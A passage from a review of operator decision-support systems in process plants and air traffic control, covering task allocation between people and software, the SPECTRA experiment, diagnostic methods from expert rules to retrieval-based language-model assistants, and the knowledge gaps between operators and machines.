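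The computer presents these findings neutrally, without recommending an action. The operator compares them with other evidence and chooses the goal. For planning, the computer shows which combinations of equipment could still perform the function, taking maintenance into account. Its stored procedures are named after functions, such as "restore heat removal", so the operator can use them without first identifying the accident.

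On the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, interactive decision-making automates much of the analysis but little of the decision. The operator no longer has to combine dozens of readings mentally but, as Rasmussen and Goodstein acknowledged, does have to find the right display or ask the right question. They suggested that signals pointing to the affected function could help.

### Moving tasks as the load changes

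All these divisions can stay fixed throughout a shift, but the operator's workload varies. A division that suits a quiet night may leave the operator with too much to do when a power dip sets off fifteen alarms. In dynamic allocation, tasks move between operator and machine as the workload changes.

Under explicit allocation, the operator decides which tasks to hand over to the machine. This is fairly easy to build, but Lemoine and colleagues point out that managing the allocation gives operators extra work when they are already overloaded.

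Under implicit allocation, the computer assigns the tasks. The difficulty is finding a good criterion. One proposal was to predict what the operator would do next and give the machine the tasks the operator was unlikely to reach, but Lemoine and colleagues considered this barely feasible because human decisions are so hard to model. Millot and a colleague, Kamoun, used optimisation instead. In simplified notation, if the operator controls n process variables and the machine controls the rest, the allocator looks for the n that

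minimises E(n), subject to Wmin ≤ W(n) ≤ Wmax

E is the process error and W is the operator's workload. W has a lower limit because an operator with almost nothing to do may lose track of what the process is doing.

The Valenciennes group tested this method on a simulated continuous process, adding disturbances that the operator and the program had to correct together. Lemoine and colleagues report near-optimal control and a well-regulated workload. They give no figures, so the result is hard to assess, but the task was closer to refinery control than the tasks in the better-known air traffic experiments.

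An allocator can also switch too often. *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation* concluded that excessively short cycles of automation disrupt performance when people have several tasks. A plant operator who gets control of the reflux back every two minutes would have to work out each time what the machine had done with it. One remedy is to use separate thresholds, so that the machine takes over a task at high demand and returns it only after demand has fallen well below that point.

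### The SPECTRA experiment

The best-known comparison of explicit and implicit allocation used SPECTRA, the Valenciennes air traffic simulator. Its support system, SAINTEX, could resolve a conflict between two aircraft in level flight by turning one aside. The simulation used an imaginary sector with straight routes, like those of night traffic, and the researchers made the traffic heavy enough to overload a controller.

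In explicit mode, the controller was initially responsible for every conflict. The display marked in colour the conflicts that SAINTEX could take, and showed SAINTEX's proposed order and the deadline for issuing it. The controller could hand a conflict to SAINTEX and take it back later. In implicit mode, when the estimated demands on the controller exceeded a maximum, the software gave SAINTEX the eligible conflict with the nearest deadline, and the controller could not change the allocation.

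Millot and Vanderhaegen report results for the 15 controllers and 54 conflicts across the three conditions. Multiplying the share of conflicts detected by the share of detected conflicts treated correctly gives a combined score.

| Condition | Detected | Treated correctly once detected | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support system | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Explicit allocation | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
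| Implicit allocation | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Millot and Vanderhaegen give the first combined score as 0.73, probably because of rounding. The controllers failed to detect or correctly treat about 26% of their conflicts without help, 15% with explicit allocation and 8% with implicit allocation. Detection was the same in both aided conditions, so the difference between them comes entirely from how conflicts were treated. The extra work of managing the allocation in explicit mode may explain this difference.

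The main weakness is that the ratios cover only the conflicts allocated to the human. Suppose a run contains 18 conflicts. A controller working alone with a score of 0.74 resolves about 13. If SAINTEX takes six and the controller resolves 11 of the other twelve, the table shows 0.92 however many SAINTEX resolves. The team's total is 17 if SAINTEX resolves all six, but only 13 if it resolves two, which is no better than the controller alone.

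SAINTEX took only simple conflicts, so the ones left to the controllers were probably harder on average. This makes the controllers' improvement more impressive, but they also had fewer conflicts to handle. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from SAINTEX in particular and how much came from having less to do.

Other measures partly answer the objection. Millot and Vanderhaegen report that controller and machine together solved more conflicts than the controller alone, that this gain was larger in implicit mode, and that aircraft used less fuel with the support system. For runs with nine qualified controllers, Lemoine and colleagues report that the ratio of near misses to all conflicts was highest without help and seemed lowest in implicit mode.

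However, each condition used a different traffic scenario to stop controllers from learning the traffic, so an easier scenario could account for part of a difference between conditions. Lemoine and colleagues also do not mention rotating the order of conditions, although they describe doing so in a later experiment. If implicit mode always came last, practice may have improved its results. The published ratios do not include any measure of how much individual controllers varied.

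The workload ratings favoured allocation over working unaided, but did not favour either allocation mode over the other. Eight of the nine controllers rated the unaided run as the most demanding. Four of them found implicit mode the lightest, and four explicit mode. The controllers disliked implicit mode, however, because they could not take a conflict back when SAINTEX's solution was not the best. Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, likewise recall that controllers had limited trust in SAINTEX and wanted to be able to reclaim conflicts.

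The fixed allocation also had a practical drawback. A controller with time to spare might start resolving an easy conflict before a difficult one appeared that only a person could resolve. The software could not then move the easy conflict to SAINTEX, so the controller became overloaded anyway.

For process plants, SPECTRA mainly supports the idea that handing over whole tasks can help an overloaded person. It is weaker evidence about which tasks to hand over, because an operator who hands over control of the reflux also hands over some control of the drum level, the top temperature and the product's purity.

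### The operator who can only accept or reject

The controllers' objection to implicit mode resembles an older criticism of expert systems. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, an article from 1985, considered a hypothetical computer consultant that asks the user for data, works out a solution and presents it. He left readers to judge how typical it was, but said that engineers had built expert systems this way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

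1. The designers aim for a machine whose solutions are usually correct, so some of its solutions will be wrong.
2. The human user has to catch the wrong ones and remains responsible for the outcome.
3. The user has the authority to override the machine in principle, but in practice can only accept or reject what it offers.
4. Overriding the machine can be very costly to a user who turns out to be mistaken, and the user gets little help in telling good solutions from bad ones.
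5. The user is therefore in danger of either accepting everything, which gives up the responsibility, or finding reasons to reject everything, which makes the machine useless.

Woods called this a double bind between responsibility and authority. He contrasted it with referral to a human specialist, who usually receives both. As evidence, he cited earlier decision aids that offered solutions and a 1976 evaluation of a steel rolling mill, where automation had increased without proper attention to the operators' new role as supervisors.

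The fourth premise carries most of the weight, and a small calculation shows how it works. Let p be the operator's estimate of the probability that the machine is right, A the personal cost of accepting a wrong solution, and R the personal cost of rejecting a right one. An operator who wants to minimise expected cost accepts when

p > A / (A + R)

If the two costs are equal, the operator accepts any solution that is more likely right than wrong. If managers punish mistaken overrides so heavily that R is three times A, the threshold falls to 0.25. An operator who thinks there is a 70% chance that the program is wrong about the condenser will still follow it. If managers mainly punish people for following bad advice, A grows and the operator rejects nearly everything.

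Woods suggested a similar analysis, in which performance depends on how well a person can tell right solutions from wrong ones and how much evidence the person demands before accepting one. Better explanations can help operators tell them apart, but an operator who fears blame for overriding the computer may go on accepting poor advice until the plant changes how it assigns blame.

It is difficult for an operator to judge whether the machine's solution is right. The operator can work out a separate solution and compare the two, but this takes as long as working without the machine. It also requires skill that may fade if the machine usually does the work. Woods concluded that the operator and machine together might perform no better than the machine alone, and possibly worse.

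Operators risk the bind but may avoid it, since the premises allow them to accept some solutions and reject others. Experiments are needed to show how often they manage this, and Woods acknowledged that researchers knew very little about it.

Lemoine and colleagues argue for giving operators finished solutions in emergencies. With 13 minutes until the column trips, a stressed operator may have no plan to compare with the machine's, and a proposal is better than nothing. The researchers' justification display is meant to let the operator check the machine's reasoning instead of working out a solution from scratch. This helps only if the justification is quicker to read than the problem is to solve, and contains facts the operator can verify. An operator can easily check "The drum level will reach its trip limit in six minutes at the present reflux" against a trend on the screen, but a list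 of the rules the program applied is much harder to use.

Giving the machine full authority over some tasks removes the operator's choice to accept or reject its advice, but the operator may still care about results they cannot control. In implicit mode, SPECTRA's controllers still cared about the safety of the whole sector but could not intervene in the conflicts assigned to SAINTEX. They had even less authority than Woods's user, who can at least reject the machine's advice. This may be why they disliked implicit mode, even though they made the fewest errors in it. Laws that require human oversight make the problem more pressing if they assign that duty to an operator who lacks the time or information to carry it out.

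Woods wanted machines that help people reach a decision, for example by criticising the operator's own plan. Debernard and colleagues took a different approach in AMANDA, the air traffic project that followed SPECTRA, replacing the allocation of whole tasks with delegation. The controller sets the strategy, and the machine works out and performs the task according to it, so the controller influences the solution before the machine produces it. In a process control room, an operator might tell a program to save the column by reducing the feed before adjusting the steam, and the program would calculate the rates.

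However, an operator needs a strategy before delegating. Debernard and colleagues recognised that people often begin with only a rough one and refine it as they learn more about the situation. In the first minutes after the condenser fails, an operator who has not yet identified the fault has little to delegate.

### What operators want to keep

A later version of SPECTRA gave the task of assigning conflicts to a second person, the planning controller. In French air traffic sectors, the planning controller prepares the incoming traffic and the radar controller directs the aircraft. In tests with three pairs of qualified controllers, the planning controller assigned conflicts to the radar controller or to SAINTEX. In one condition, software proposed the assignments and the planning controller could change them.

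Lemoine and colleagues report that the radar controllers all preferred this arrangement to doing the allocation themselves, because the planning controller had more information, got it earlier and perhaps had more time. They left about a third of the sector's traffic to SAINTEX but kept checking what it did. They also thought the system would be useless in real traffic, which was then too light to justify it, and unusable because it ignored weather and military zones. Six people are a small sample, but a plant could try something similar by letting the shift supervisor decide which tasks the software takes when an operator is busy.

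More recent research on control rooms also finds that staff are generally willing to delegate routine, well-defined tasks but want to keep decisions with serious consequences. In power-grid control rooms, for example, operators tend to welcome automated monitoring and diagnosis but expect a person to approve major changes. Emergency dispatchers are more open to software that filters and ranks information, while maritime operators are warier because they doubt that it can handle unusual conditions. These findings concern attitudes, and SPECTRA suggests that people may not perform best under the arrangement they prefer.

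## How support systems reach their advice and where they fail

A program goes from sensor readings to a recommendation in up to four steps, whether an operator delegates a task to it or only asks it for advice: checking the readings, detecting a departure from normal, diagnosing the cause and choosing a response. Some methods cover all four and others stop at detection, so a plant may run several side by side.

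### Rules from specialists

An expert system first turns readings into statements, such as "column pressure is high" for anything above 1.15 bar. It then searches for rules whose conditions match the statements. For the failing condenser, a specialist might have supplied this rule: if the pressure is high, the cooling valve is fully open and the drum level is falling, then the column has lost condensation and the operator should reduce its load. One rule's conclusion can be another's condition, so the program may apply several rules in turn before it displays advice.

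The method is fast and needs no mathematical model of the plant, but it works only if somebody anticipated the situation. If the cooling valve jams at 80% just as the condenser fails, the rule doesn't apply because it requires the valve to be fully open. The program then displays nothing or matches a rule for another fault, such as excess boiling. An experienced operator would probably still suspect the condenser because the other signs point to it.

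Engineers call a support system brittle when it fails sharply in situations its designers did not foresee. *Managing Abnormal Situations II*, a 1990s Honeywell paper by Bullemer, Cochran and colleagues, describes experts' rules as more brittle than methods that reason from a model of the plant. For example, the mass balance that Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted computers to apply would still work with the valve jammed at 80%. But most chemical processes are unique, which makes accurate models hard to build.

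Fixed thresholds can also treat nearly identical readings differently. A pressure of 1.151 bar counts as high and 1.149 bar does not, although the difference may be smaller than the instrument's error. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism of two rule-based systems for nuclear control rooms, arguing that such systems are difficult to apply when the situation is uncertain.

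### Statistical monitoring

Principal component analysis finds the main patterns in which a plant's measurements rise and fall together. Engineers apply it to records of normal operation, after rescaling each measurement so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, or typical spread, is 1. The program then splits each new set of readings into a part that the patterns account for and a remainder. It sends an alert if either is unusually large. The size of the remainder is

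Q = |x − PPᵀx|²

where x is the list of rescaled readings and the columns of P are the patterns.

In the simulated column, for example, the pressure controller opened the cooling valve further when Vyas and Mercangöz made the cooling water warmer, so the two measurements normally rise together. Suppose their correlation is 0.9 and the program keeps one pattern, in which both rise equally. On a hot day, both may be two standard deviations above average. The pattern fully accounts for this, so Q is 0. If the condenser is starting to foul, the valve may be two standard deviations above average while the water temperature is average. The pattern then accounts for one standard deviation of each, leaving +1 for the valve and −1 for the water. Q is 2, twenty times its usual average of 0.1. An ordinary alarm on the valve opening would react the same way in both cases.

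The alert includes neither a cause nor a remedy. Both measurements contribute equally to the remainder, so a fouled condenser looks exactly like a hot day with a thermometer that reads too low. The operator has to tell them apart and choose the response. The program also sends alerts when the crew deliberately runs the plant in a way that is not in the records.

The main attraction of support systems is early warning. Process Engineering's *Extension for abnormality research* (2000) quotes Honeywell's claim that mathematical and statistical techniques showed promise for identifying faults hours or even days before traditional alarms. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) traces later work on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that many researchers use for testing, from multivariate statistics to deep neural networks.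 Some researchers now pair principal components with a language model that explains the likely root cause. These tools advise but cannot change setpoints.

### Weighing probabilities and costs

An influence diagram covers the remaining steps, diagnosis and choice. It starts from a Bayesian network, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables influencing it. The designers then add the operator's possible decisions and the cost of each outcome. For an action a, possible causes h and evidence e, the expected utility is

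EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

with the sum running over all the causes. The program recommends the action with the highest result.

Take the column with high pressure and a wide-open cooling valve, and suppose only two causes are possible. Warm cooling water accounts for nine such cases in ten, and a failed condenser for the tenth. The drum level falls in 90% of condenser failures but only 5% of warm-water cases. If the level is falling, the probability of a failed condenser is

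(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

The table adds invented utilities, in thousands of dollars.

| Action | If the water is warm | If the condenser has failed | Expected utility before checking the level | Expected utility once the level is falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −120 | −12 | −80 |
| Reduce the load | −15 | −30 | −16.5 | −25 |
| Shut down | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 |

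The program recommends waiting when it does not yet have a reading of the drum level, and reducing the load once the level is falling. It switches when the probability of a failed condenser passes one in seven. If the designers set the penalty for a trip at 240 instead of 120, it switches at one in fifteen, so the advice depends on how bad they judge each outcome to be as well as on the state of the plant.

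### The formaldehyde-plant recommender

Mietkiewicz and colleagues built a recommender of this kind for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde solution from methanol and air. Two of their three test faults concern a tank that needs a flow of nitrogen to maintain its pressure. If the nitrogen stops while a pump keeps drawing from the tank, the pressure drops and the tank may collapse. The program works as follows:

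1. It enters the current readings into the network and tests whether they conflict.
2. If they do, it looks for a fault that would explain the conflict.
3. With that fault entered, it projects the process ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and finds the option with the highest expected utility for each decision. It lists an option only if it differs from the normal setting.
4. If the option is a range of values, a separately trained program proposes a single value. The operator sees this value if it lies inside the range, and otherwise sees the range.
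5. The display shows the recommended actions, the fault and its possible consequences. If there was no conflict in the first step, the program recommends only monitoring.

The test for conflict compares how likely the readings would be if they were independent with how likely they are together:

conf(e) = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)]

A positive result means that the readings fit together poorly. Suppose automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, mostly under manual control, so the two coincide only 0.5% of the time. The ratio is (0.95 × 0.05) / 0.005, or 9.5, and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. Now suppose a control-valve failure has a probability of 0.5% and accounts for 90% of the cases where they coincide. Adding the failure to the evidence lowers the measure to about −2.9. The program adopts the failure as the diagnosis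 because it resolves the conflict, even though it was improbable beforehand.

Reinforcement learning supplies the single value in the fourth step. A program tries actions and receives a penalty for each, equal to the total distance of the process variables from their setpoints, so it learns which settings bring the process back quickly. The influence diagram cannot easily be this precise because it works with ranges, and narrower ranges make its probability tables much larger. If pressure depends on the mass and volume of gas, the table has 1,000 entries when each variable has ten ranges and a million when each has a hundred.

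For the first test fault, the diagram recommends switching off automatic control and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The trained program narrows this to 5.6. Mietkiewicz and colleagues treat the program as a black box and use the range to guard against strange values. But nothing guards against a mistake in the diagram itself. If the diagram identifies the wrong fault, a value inside the recommended range can still be wrong.

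In the second test fault, the main nitrogen supply fails, but the program first diagnoses a control valve fault because both faults produce the same low flow. The conflict remains ten seconds later, so the program changes its diagnosis and recommends the backup supply. The backup takes two minutes to start, and meanwhile the operator reduces the pump's power to slow the loss of pressure. The first diagnosis did little harm because the program could test it within seconds, whereas the effects of a mistaken change to a distillation column's feed might not show up for many minutes.

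Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered a model of the entire process infeasible within their project, so they built a smaller one for the third fault, which was in the heat recovery section. Such a model will help little with other faults, so it has some of the brittleness of rules.

The details of such a model also need careful checking. The article attributes an explosion of the tank to pressures below 96,800 pascals, but the danger at low pressure is collapse. This is presumably a slip in the text, but the same slip in the program would give the operator a warning that calls for the opposite of the correct response. In trials, mostly with students, the recommender sped up responses to two of the three faults but lowered one measure of situation awareness.

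### Assistants that retrieve documents

A language-model assistant can use a plant's manuals, procedures and incident reports without anyone turning them into rules or probability tables. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program divides the documents into passages and indexes them. When the operator asks a question, the program finds the passages that match best and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer from those passages and any live readings it has received.

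The system can retrieve the wrong passages. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that retrieved text may be irrelevant or conflicting and may confuse the model, and judges that such models currently work best in control rooms as backup assistants. For the failing condenser, a search for "high column pressure" might return the procedure for hot afternoons, because its wording matches and operators have written about that problem most often.

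Finding the right procedure may still not be enough. A system may retrieve the passage about starting the spare cooling pump but miss an interlock described in a second document, or a maintenance entry in a third showing that the pump is out of service. *From Detection to Action* (2026) considers document retrieval less suitable when recovery depends on tracing such relations between equipment, faults, interlocks and operating modes. One remedy is to store the relations explicitly in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Another is to combine the language model with a probabilistic model, as in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025). Both require some of the modelling work that retrieval was supposed to avoid.

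*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed plan for such an assistant at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The assistant would help the operators of FIT, a detector that supplies the main trigger for the larger ALICE experiment. ALICE cannot record physics data without FIT. Like process plant operators, FIT's operators watch alarms around the clock, follow written procedures and call experts about problems they cannot resolve.

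In the proposed design, simple statistics and rules detect anomalies, such as a sensor reading that departs from its recent median. A classifier trained on past incidents grades each anomaly as information, warning or critical. The language model then alternates between reasoning and looking up live data, alarm histories or documents, and writes step-by-step guidance. The model cannot change the grade, so a mistaken explanation would not turn a critical anomaly into a minor one.

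To guard against outdated documents, Mermer and colleagues have experts give every document a period of validity and retire it or mark it obsolete when a new procedure replaces it. Each answer includes the version and date of the passages it draws on. In the first trial, the assistant can only read data, and operators would have to confirm any commands it issued later. The control network has no internet connection, so the team has to run and maintain the language model locally.

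The proposal contains no results. The team intends to compare how long diagnosis takes with and without the assistant, and wants at least 95% of answers to arrive within a few seconds. Operators will also mark suggestions as correct, partially correct or incorrect. These marks could overstate accuracy, because an operator misled by a plausible diagnosis may mark it correct. Comparing the suggestions with what the experts eventually find would be a stricter test.

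### Failures that all the methods share

Faulty sensors can mislead every method. If the drum-level sensor on the column sticks at its normal reading as the condenser fails, the steady reading lowers the probability of a failed condenser in the influence diagram above from 10% to about 1%. The program then recommends waiting, with more confidence than before the faulty reading.

Bullemer and colleagues point out that sensors and actuators fail fairly often. Aerospace engineers commonly install redundant sensors and take a majority vote, but triple sensors are too expensive for most process plants. A cheaper check is to compare related measurements. For example, if the cooling water is picking up much less heat, less vapour must be condensing, so a steady drum level is suspicious unless the reflux or product flow has also fallen.

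Changes to the plant also make a model inaccurate. Nimmo and Cochran's *Future of Supervisory Systems in Process Industries* describes Formentor, a European decision support system with prototypes at BP's Grangemouth chemical plant in Scotland and Total's refinery in Le Havre. Both prototypes met many of their technical goals, but the companies abandoned them. Small changes to equipment and operation kept making the model outdated, and each change required work by specialists the plants could not spare. Operators also made little use of Formentor during upsets because it had a separate display, and they would not leave the screens they needed to control the process.

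Nimmo and Cochran worked for Honeywell, which was developing a rival system out of separate modules, so they had a reason to blame Formentor's single large model. But the maintenance problem also affects other designs, because rules, probability tables, statistical records of normal operation and plant manuals all become outdated when a plant replaces a condenser.

Advice can also arrive too late. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists response time among the main constraints on using language models in plants. Influence diagrams take longer to compute as designers add time steps and finer ranges. In the condenser case, 13 minutes must cover detection, diagnosis, the operator's reading and checking, and the delay before the column responds.

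Finally, the programs often give no warning when they cannot handle a situation. If hydrogen from the reactor collects in the condenser and blocks condensation, the influence diagram still divides all the probability between warm water and a failed condenser, because the designers included no other cause. A language model can write just as fluently from the wrong procedure as from the right one. An expert system displays nothing when no rule matches, just as it does when the plant is running normally. Principal components do better, since a large remainder shows that the readings are unlike anything in the records. An engineer could treat a large remainder as a warning to doubt the other programs' advice.

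### Two detectors in series

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a program and its operator as two detectors in series. The program monitors noisy data and sends an alert when the evidence passes a threshold. The operator then examines evidence that partly overlaps with the program's and confirms or rejects the alert.

Rare faults make this second decision difficult. Suppose a program makes 1,000 checks in a 12-hour shift and a fault is present in 1% of them. It detects 95% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of the healthy checks. The probability that an alert is real is

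(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

The operator receives about 59 alerts in the shift, one every 12 minutes, and roughly five out of six are false. The alert rate still meets the target of one alarm per 10 minutes given in *The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium* (Downes, 2017). If each alert takes three minutes to investigate, the operator spends almost three hours on alerts, about two and a half of them on healthy equipment.

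Now suppose the operator has time for only 20 alerts, picks them at random and recognises 90% of the real faults among them. If noise is normally distributed, as is standard to assume, raising the program's threshold to reduce false alarms to 1% would also reduce detection to about 83%.

| Threshold | Alerts per shift | Share that are real | Faults confirmed if the operator checks every alert | Faults confirmed if the operator checks at most 20 |
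|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 59 | 16% | 8.6 of 10 | 2.9 of 10 |
| Higher | 18 | 46% | 7.5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |

With the higher threshold, the program misses more faults, but the busy operator confirms more than twice as many as with the lower one. An operator with plenty of time does better with the lower threshold. Designers usually choose the threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the machine alone, but Sorkin and Woods found more generally that this is not the best choice for the machine and operator together. They concluded that large improvements are possible if designers take the operator's workload into account.

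In his 1985 article, Woods also concluded that a program's output is better treated as evidence than as a solution to accept or reject. Its value as evidence falls quickly if the program is biased towards or against sending alerts, even if it is a sensitive detector. In the example, an alert at the lower threshold raises the probability of a fault from 1% to only 16%.

The example optimistically assumes that the operator's skill stays the same whatever the program does. People may stop paying attention to the program's advice. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that users tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help.

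### The cost of fitting each plant

In 1989 Honeywell formed a task force with 25 customers to deal with excessive alarms, and an explosion at a Phillips petrochemical plant that October made the work more urgent. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium followed in 1992. Its members included Honeywell, large petrochemical companies, software firms and universities. From 1994, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) paid about half of a $16.6 million programme to develop a support system called AEGIS.

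Bullemer and colleagues describe AEGIS as a set of cooperating programs that estimate the state of the plant, set goals, plan and carry out responses, communicate with the crew and monitor the system's own performance. The programs post their results in a shared memory, so engineers can replace one without rewriting the others. Several diagnostic methods run together because each is good at identifying different faults.

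The first AEGIS prototype identified the problems in all 22 test scenarios on a simulated refinery unit. Some faults developed over an hour, and it identified these, on average, before readings had drifted by 5% of their scale. But the engineers introduced the faults themselves, and Bullemer and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal when faults are rare. The second prototype covered two simulated units and already needed descriptions of more than 700 pieces of equipment, 400 operating goals and 4,500 possible malfunctions.

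Cochran, Miller and Bullemer, in *Abnormal Situation Management in Petrochemical Plants*, explain why this was a commercial problem by comparing AEGIS with the Pilot's Associate, a US Air Force program to develop an assistant for pilots. Aircraft of one type are largely the same, but "no two plants are alike", so someone had to describe each plant afresh. A plant also has thousands of variables to monitor, compared with hundreds in an aircraft. Cochran and colleagues guessed that the military might pay $10 million initially for a system, and a plant between $10,000 and $1 million. AEGIS therefore had to cover perhaps ten times as many variables for a tenth of the money or less. The consortium hoped to reduce the work of describing each plant with tools that reused existing drawings and procedures, but left these tools for later phases.

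A separate Honeywell project on neural networks for process control faced a similar obstacle. The Advanced Technology Program, the NIST scheme that helped fund both projects, found that the initial investment was too high for any of the partner companies to commercialise the resulting technology.

After the government money ended, the consortium's members paid for further research themselves. Downes put their spending since 1997 at about $40 million, and two years later Honeywell's *Managing Human Reliability* (2019) put it at about $45 million. Downes's history of the consortium does not mention AEGIS. Its main recommendations are to reduce alarms, improve displays, keep procedures up to date and train operators. On Shell's Shearwater platform in the North Sea, for example, better alarm management cut alarms from 28,800 a day to 288.

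The research did reach industry in other forms. *ASM Consortium celebrates 20th anniversary* reports that member companies helped Honeywell choose and develop products based on it, and that the consortium sells its guidelines to non-members. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), the alarm standard ISA-18.2 also builds on the consortium's work. Guidelines are much easier to transfer between plants than a diagnostic model, because each plant's staff can adapt them without describing every malfunction to a computer.

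Honeywell has since returned to more ambitious systems. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) announces one for the petrochemical company Borouge. *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, recommends "physical AI" for refineries and other sites where people can no longer keep up with the exceptions.

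Language models could make such systems cheaper to fit to a plant because they can use documents the plant already has. In 2017, Downes hoped that AI would make early fault detection cheaper to develop and would extract guidance from equipment manuals. But CERN's plan still requires experts to select, label and retire documents, and a refinery would have to keep doing this as its equipment and procedures changed.

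## Differences in knowledge between operator and machine

A support system with working sensors and an up-to-date model can still give bad advice because it lacks a fact that the operator knows. The operator can also misuse good advice by not knowing the assumptions behind it. Some difference in knowledge is useful because the operator and the system can each supply information that the other lacks. It becomes a problem when one acts on a mistake that the other could have corrected.

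At the failing condenser, four gaps could cause this:

1. The machine lacks the operator's local knowledge, for example that contractors are working on the cooling-water line this morning.
2. The operator lacks the machine's model and may not realise that it includes only two causes of high pressure.
3. Both may lack the designer's reasons, such as why the column trips when the reflux drum runs low.
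4. Each may be ignorant of what the other is trying to do. The operator may be saving liquid in the drum while a program plans for full production.

### Local knowledge

Rasmussen and Goodstein expected operators to contribute knowledge of current maintenance work and the experience that crews gain by running the plant, both of which a designer's model lacks. Some of this experience is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words. For example, an operator may sense that a pressure trend is wrong for a cold morning but be unable to say why. For the same reason, specialists often struggle to explain their reasoning to the engineers who build expert systems.

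One local fact can reverse a recommendation. With high pressure and a wide-open cooling valve, the influence diagram described earlier put the chance of a failed condenser at 10% and recommended waiting. An operator who knows about the contractors might put it at 50%. Under the program's cost table, reducing the load is better than waiting once the chance passes one in seven, so the operator should reduce the load before the drum level starts to fall. The program's model of the column and its cost for a trip match the operator's understanding, but no sensor measures the presence of contractors.

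The operator could correct the program if there were a place to enter the fact. In the computer consultant that Woods criticised, the machine selects the data it needs and the user supplies them. Woods noted that some designers of medical systems had proposed letting physicians enter any facts they thought important, even if the program did not use them. This was meant to make physicians more willing to accept the program's answers. A control-room program designed this way would store the note about the contractors but still recommend waiting. This could be worse than having no place for notes, because the operator might assume that the program had taken the contractors into account.

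Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted operators to record the maintenance state of equipment and their own experience in an expert system, which would help them choose among plans. They thought the expert systems of the 1980s would probably be more reliable at ranking plans than at diagnosing faults.

### The machine's model

Woods quoted a 1984 account of an engineer who used a program to lay out integrated circuits. The program did nearly all the work but left five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix. He did not know why it had placed the other parts where it did, so he had to rethink the problem from the beginning. A program that adjusts a distillation column's feed, steam and reflux until it can adjust them no further would leave the operator in a similar position, with only minutes to solve the problem.

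Operators can also misread the numbers a program displays. Woods pointed out that many diagnostic programs calculated likelihood scores for which only the order was meaningful, but displayed them as if the size of the differences mattered too. If a program gives condenser failure a score of 80 and warm cooling water a score of 40, an operator will naturally conclude that condenser failure is twice as likely, when the scores may only mean that it is more likely.

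Companies sometimes have a commercial reason to hide the model. Woods met developers who worried that printing the rules behind each answer would help competitors copy the product. Others feared that technicians who learned too much from good explanations would leave and set up rival businesses.

### The designer's reasons

Rasmussen and Goodstein listed what engineers usually document: plant layout, pump performance curves, the properties of steam, the behaviour of cooling circuits, mass and energy balances, and the limits on production and risk. Engineers also have established methods for working out how a component affects the functions above it in the means-ends hierarchy. The manuals usually leave out the reasons for the design, which an operator needs most when considering whether to override an interlock.

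Millot and Vanderhaegen describe a way to analyse such decisions, which researchers have applied to workers who removed safety barriers on industrial rotary presses. It considers the benefit of the action (B), the acceptable cost of keeping the situation under control (C) and the damage if control fails (D). In simplified form, if p is the probability of staying in control, the value of the override is

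U = p(B − C) − (1 − p)D

Suppose the operator wants to bypass the trip on low drum level because a colleague expects to restore the cooling soon. In this invented example, avoiding the trip saves $120,000, the extra work costs $10,000, and the cooling has an 80% chance of returning in time. If the trip only keeps the reflux pump from running dry, failure might cost $100,000. U is then $68,000, so the override looks worthwhile. But the designers may have added the trip because a dry pump can damage its seal and leak hot acetone, which could catch fire. If that would cost $5 million, U is −$912,000.

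The operator can estimate B, C and p from the control room, but not D, which depends on why the trip is there. A diagnostic program trained on plant data would not reveal D either, because if the trip has always worked, the data contain no record of what it prevented. Rasmussen and Goodstein named mistaken overruling of automatic safety actions as one of the major prediction problems in safety assessments.

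Operators also need to know the reasons behind written procedures. A procedure for lost condenser cooling may depend on the spare pump being available, and an operator who does not know this cannot judge whether the procedure still applies during maintenance. According to Rasmussen and Goodstein, the information needed to carry out a procedure is typically not enough for people to notice and recover from their own errors.

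Plants have usually filled this gap with people. They keep technical supervisors on call, and nuclear plants have had resident technical advisers and technical support centres. Rasmussen and Goodstein proposed storing designers' reasons in an expert system that could also tutor operators, and using another program to collect them. A language model could now search old project minutes for these reasons, but it would find only those that somebody wrote down. Recording why a trip exists is easiest while its designers are still discussing it.

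### What the other partner is doing

Some of the clearest cases of this gap come from aviation and medicine. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes studies of pilots using flight management computers, which fly the aircraft according to instructions the pilots type in. At busy moments, pilots easily lost track of what the computer was doing. They missed mode changes it made without their input, and when the pace increased they tended to switch to simpler, more direct control. Pilots also got fewer clues about a colleague's intentions from seeing them type than from seeing them use older controls.

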